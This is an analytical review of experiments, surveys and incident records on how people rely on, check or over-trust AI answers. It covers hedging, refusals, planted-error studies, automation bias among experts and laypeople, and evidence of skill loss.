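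A follow-up by the same lead researchers, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to OpenAI's claim. In it, 50 people played with two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent also used expressions of certainty, and the other also used hedges. Players relied on the moderate phrases 57.4% of the time when the hesitant agent used them and 52.4% of the time when the confident one did.

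OpenAI would predict this pattern, since frequent hedging increased reliance on the less hedged answers. But the reason seems to differ from OpenAI's explanation that users come to trust the model's cautious approach. These players rated the hesitant agent as less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and fewer wanted to work with it again (39.8% against 74%). "I'm pretty sure" probably sounds stronger next to "it could be" than next to "I'm certain".

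The five-point difference is also less reliable than it looks. The significance test appears to treat 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as independent observations, which would make almost any difference look significant. The players saw only the agents' opening phrases, not their answers, so they could not judge whether an answer was plausible.

### How informative hedges can let more errors through

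Hedging can lead users to accept more errors, even if they don't trust the model more, because it changes which answers they check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that checking an answer always reveals an error. A user who sees no hedges and checks half of the answers at random will, on average, catch 10 errors and accept 10. If the model hedges on 10 answers, 8 of which are wrong, a user who checks only those 10 will accept the other 12 errors, even though the hedges are very accurate.

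| What the user checks | Number of checks | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the answers, without hedges to go by | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the hedged answers | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| The hedged answers and 15 others | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| The hedged answers and 40 others | 50 | 13 | 7 |

A user who treats a hedge as the only reason to check an answer accepts two more errors than before. The hedges are still useful, because the user could also check 15 of the other answers and do as well as before with half the effort. Marvin's players came close to relying on hedges alone, looking up about 90% of hedged answers and about 10% of plain ones.

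The result also depends on how much people would check without hedges. If the user would otherwise have checked fewer than 40 answers, checking only the hedged ones catches more errors. This case may be more realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that participants who saw no hedges based their answers on their own web search only about 19% of the time, though many said they had read the sources the AI linked to.

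Hedges placed at random are much less useful than hedges that track errors. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, ten random hedges would fall on only 2 of the errors on average, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would accept the other 18. GPT-5's ordinary wording on SimpleQA was about as uninformative as random hedging.

### Refusals and repeated warnings

Kim's system and Marvin always offered an answer, so none of these experiments can show whether users heed refusals, or whether seeing a model refuse makes them trust its other answers more. This matters for a model like Gemini 4 Carbon, which often declines when it doesn't know. Extra trust in its other answers would be largely deserved, but it would not be if the model refused only on policy grounds.

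Users may struggle to tell these cases apart. Kim and colleagues report that a few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or because of restrictions on medical advice. Someone who interprets a refusal that way has no reason to think the model lacks the answer.

OpenAI also predicts that users may pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time. In the short run, Marvin's players paid more attention to hedges. When the hedges were accurate, reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds. Even players who saw five false alarms, in which Marvin hedged on a right answer, went on to choose correctly 98% of the time.

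But neither a game of 50 rounds nor Kim's single session can show what happens after weeks of use. Marvin's players also learned the result of every choice immediately, which chatbot users seldom do. Someone who ignores a hedge about mixing two medicines and feels fine afterwards may conclude that the warning was unnecessary, even if the answer was wrong.

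## Evidence on whether users catch wrong answers

Most wrong answers are not hedged, so users have to catch them unaided. Researchers test whether they do by giving participants answers known to be wrong. The results depend heavily on whether participants could have worked out the right answer themselves.

### When people cannot check

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants typed their answers and could always say they didn't know. In each of five experiments, some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time, and the rest had no AI.

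In Study 1a, participants could query the model live, and in the later studies they saw wrong answers it had given earlier. They chose whether to look at the AI's answer, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, about half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
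|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they got fewer questions right. In Study 3, with no money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. Only Study 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

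Putting money at stake made people ask for the AI's answer less often, but raised the share of right answers among people with AI by only five to seven percentage points. The researchers predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but found no significant evidence of this. Even with money at stake, people did far worse with the AI than without it. At the rates in Study 3, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

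Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice cannot be sensible delegation, but participants did not know the advice was bad. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to models like these had some reason to trust the answer, like the person in Fok and Weld's example who follows a system that is almost always right. People will also say "I don't know" less often when they receive a plausible answer, whether from an AI or a friend.

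The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because people gave up answers they would have got right. But the scoring may exaggerate the fall. One question asked what vehicle a character drives. It was a Toyota, and the researchers accepted "a car" as correct. Step 3.5 Flash answered that it was a Fiat 500, so people could get credit for a vague guess but not for copying the model's answer.

### When people could work it out

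Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which can be solved by thinking but tempt people with a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

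In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult GPT-4o on each of seven puzzles, and another 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

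That figure overstates the model's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. The hedging experiments, which measure reliance by agreement, have the same problem. Accuracy is a better measure of the effect. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the model got 71.0% right where it was right and 31.5% right where it was wrong, so good advice raised accuracy by 25 points and bad advice lowered it by 14.

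On average, people were somewhat more accurate with a model that was wrong half the time than with no model (about 51% compared with 46%). But their confidence rose more than their accuracy did, from 65.3% to 77.0%.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of advice in general. Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately, and chatbot users seldom get feedback this quickly.

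Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their measure doesn't quite show minimal scrutiny, because it counts every wrong answer a person took from the model, including any the person thought about carefully and still believed.

### When checking takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort. The original paper on the experiment reports more mixed results.

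Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed each participant ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", which participants had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand. Half of the participants only had to reject a wrong figure, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

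Participants who had to type accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more likely to accept any figure, right or wrong, which looks like overreliance if one counts only the missed errors.

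How often people caught an error depended on its type:

| Error in the AI's figure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were on the screen, but participants had to understand them to spot the last kind of error. A lack of understanding also caused underreliance. One figure was technically correct, but seeing why required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

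People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This correlation comes from the minority of participants who had completed a survey on their attitudes a week earlier. Making the first three figures wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the remaining seven, possibly because people who miss an early error learn nothing from it.

People respond to errors they know about. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

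If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore undervalued the tool, and they undervalued the most reliable version most. This may have been reasonable, since they had to write the instructions themselves and could not be sure of writing them well.

### Experts doing their own work

Experts seem to be better at catching wrong answers. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies with conflicting results on automation bias. Most of the studies that found the bias used online workers or gave experts tasks unlike their real jobs. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and four more found little or none. The counts are slightly inconsistent, because Ziadeh and Knoche report nine studies that found the bias but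 describe ten. Most of the systems studied were not chatbots.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That can only be part of the explanation. Money reduced overreliance a little in the film experiments, and money with feedback reduced it more in the puzzle experiment, but a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment. Knowledge probably matters too, because an expert can often see that an answer is wrong without extra work.

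Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct judgement at a rate of about 7%. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The 7% is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8% because it excludes cases where the expert was initially wrong.

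Experts can also make errors of omission. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled passages of text with automatic suggestions. When a suggestion marked the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the median expert accepted it unchanged only 17% of the time. But experts who started with suggestions already filled in were less active in adding labels of their own, an effect that a study would miss if it counted only accepted errors.

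### What these experiments can show

Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice give good evidence of how the advice affects people's accuracy, if they randomly assign people to get right advice, wrong advice or none. But they don't measure how often people accept mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

If people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a model would raise their accuracy if the model was right more than about 36% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% on their own. With a model that was always wrong, as in the film experiments, they would get 31.5%.

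People might behave differently when errors are rare. OpenAI predicts that users check a model's answers less as they come to trust it. If so, users would be more likely to miss a rare error than one of the frequent errors in these experiments, and the experiments would understate the danger of each rare error.

A further limitation is that paid online participants have little to lose from a wrong answer about a turtle, and they may hurry. Someone asking about their own medicine has more reason to check, though a tired employee with a deadline may have less. Paid participants are not necessarily careless, however. Those in the emissions experiment spent nearly a minute on each table, and Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in a university laboratory and online.

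### Surveys and skill loss

Surveys reach people in their ordinary jobs, but they depend on what people notice about themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues as research on deskilling. The survey found self-reported reductions in cognitive effort. That doesn't establish a loss of skill, because someone who puts less effort into a task with AI may still do it well without AI.

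People also misjudge their own reliance. In the 2021 labelling study, users who started with suggestions took less initiative in adding labels, yet reported the opposite in their exit surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but participants rated their own critical thinking. Even with a better test, the link could arise because people who dislike analytical work turn to AI more often.

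To establish skill loss, researchers need to test people without AI before and after a period of using it, and ideally compare them with a group that never used it. The best evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a clinical study that measured performance directly. Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using AI support.

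This result fits OpenAI's warning that users may lose important skills. But other things may have changed over those months, and spotting tumours with an AI's help is quite different from asking a chatbot questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls research in this area nascent. None of this evidence tests OpenAI's related worry that people who depend on a model may never learn a skill.

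### Incident records

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, looked for overreliance in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. One of the paper's 17 authors, Lama Ahmad, works at OpenAI.

The researchers had three language models label each report. They counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One researcher checked the labels. Overreliance incidents grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

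The growth fits OpenAI's forecast that overreliance increases with a model's reach. It is weak evidence that individual users have become more likely to over-rely, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident. Greater press interest could also produce more reports. The count covers all kinds of AI, not only chatbots, and a news story may not describe how carefully anyone checked the AI's output.

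Incident records also leave out errors that nobody discovers. For example, lawyers who filed a brief that cited six invented cases made the news because someone tried to look the cases up.

### Measuring reliance in conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is a general lack of empirical evidence on overreliance on language models, and they put this down partly to poor measures. Most experiments ask whether a person accepts or rejects an answer. That works when the AI says "yes" or "533", but the authors give several reasons why it fails for chatbots:

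- **Long conversations.** A user may reject the model's first plan but keep its framing of the problem, and no single moment of acceptance exists to record.
- **Partly correct text.** A user may keep three sound paragraphs of an essay and one false date. Calling the whole essay accepted or rejected hides the mistake.
- **Questions without a right answer.** There is no answer key for whether to leave a job or a partner.

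They propose measuring how much of the model's text survives in the user's final version, tracking its influence from turn to turn, and recording whether users open the sources. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, counting users as overreliant if they rely on the model and fail to achieve their goal. This requires no answer key but confuses bad decisions with bad luck, since a job seeker who follows excellent advice and is still turned down would count as overreliant.

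### Will better models end the problem?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance will remain a problem even as models make fewer errors. They grant that traditional cases would become rarer with a "superhuman" AI, but say the remaining errors will be harder to detect because a more capable model's output is more convincing. They add that people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons.

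The emissions experiment gives some support to the first part of this reply. Suppose a model makes 100 digit errors and 100 errors that break the counting rules, and users catch each kind at the rate Beck and colleagues found. They would catch 113 of the 200 errors, or 57%. If a better model made no digit errors but just as many rule errors, users would catch only 31% of its errors.

But users now miss 69 errors instead of 87. Although the remaining errors are harder to spot, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect, users are better off unless they also check less or take more risks.
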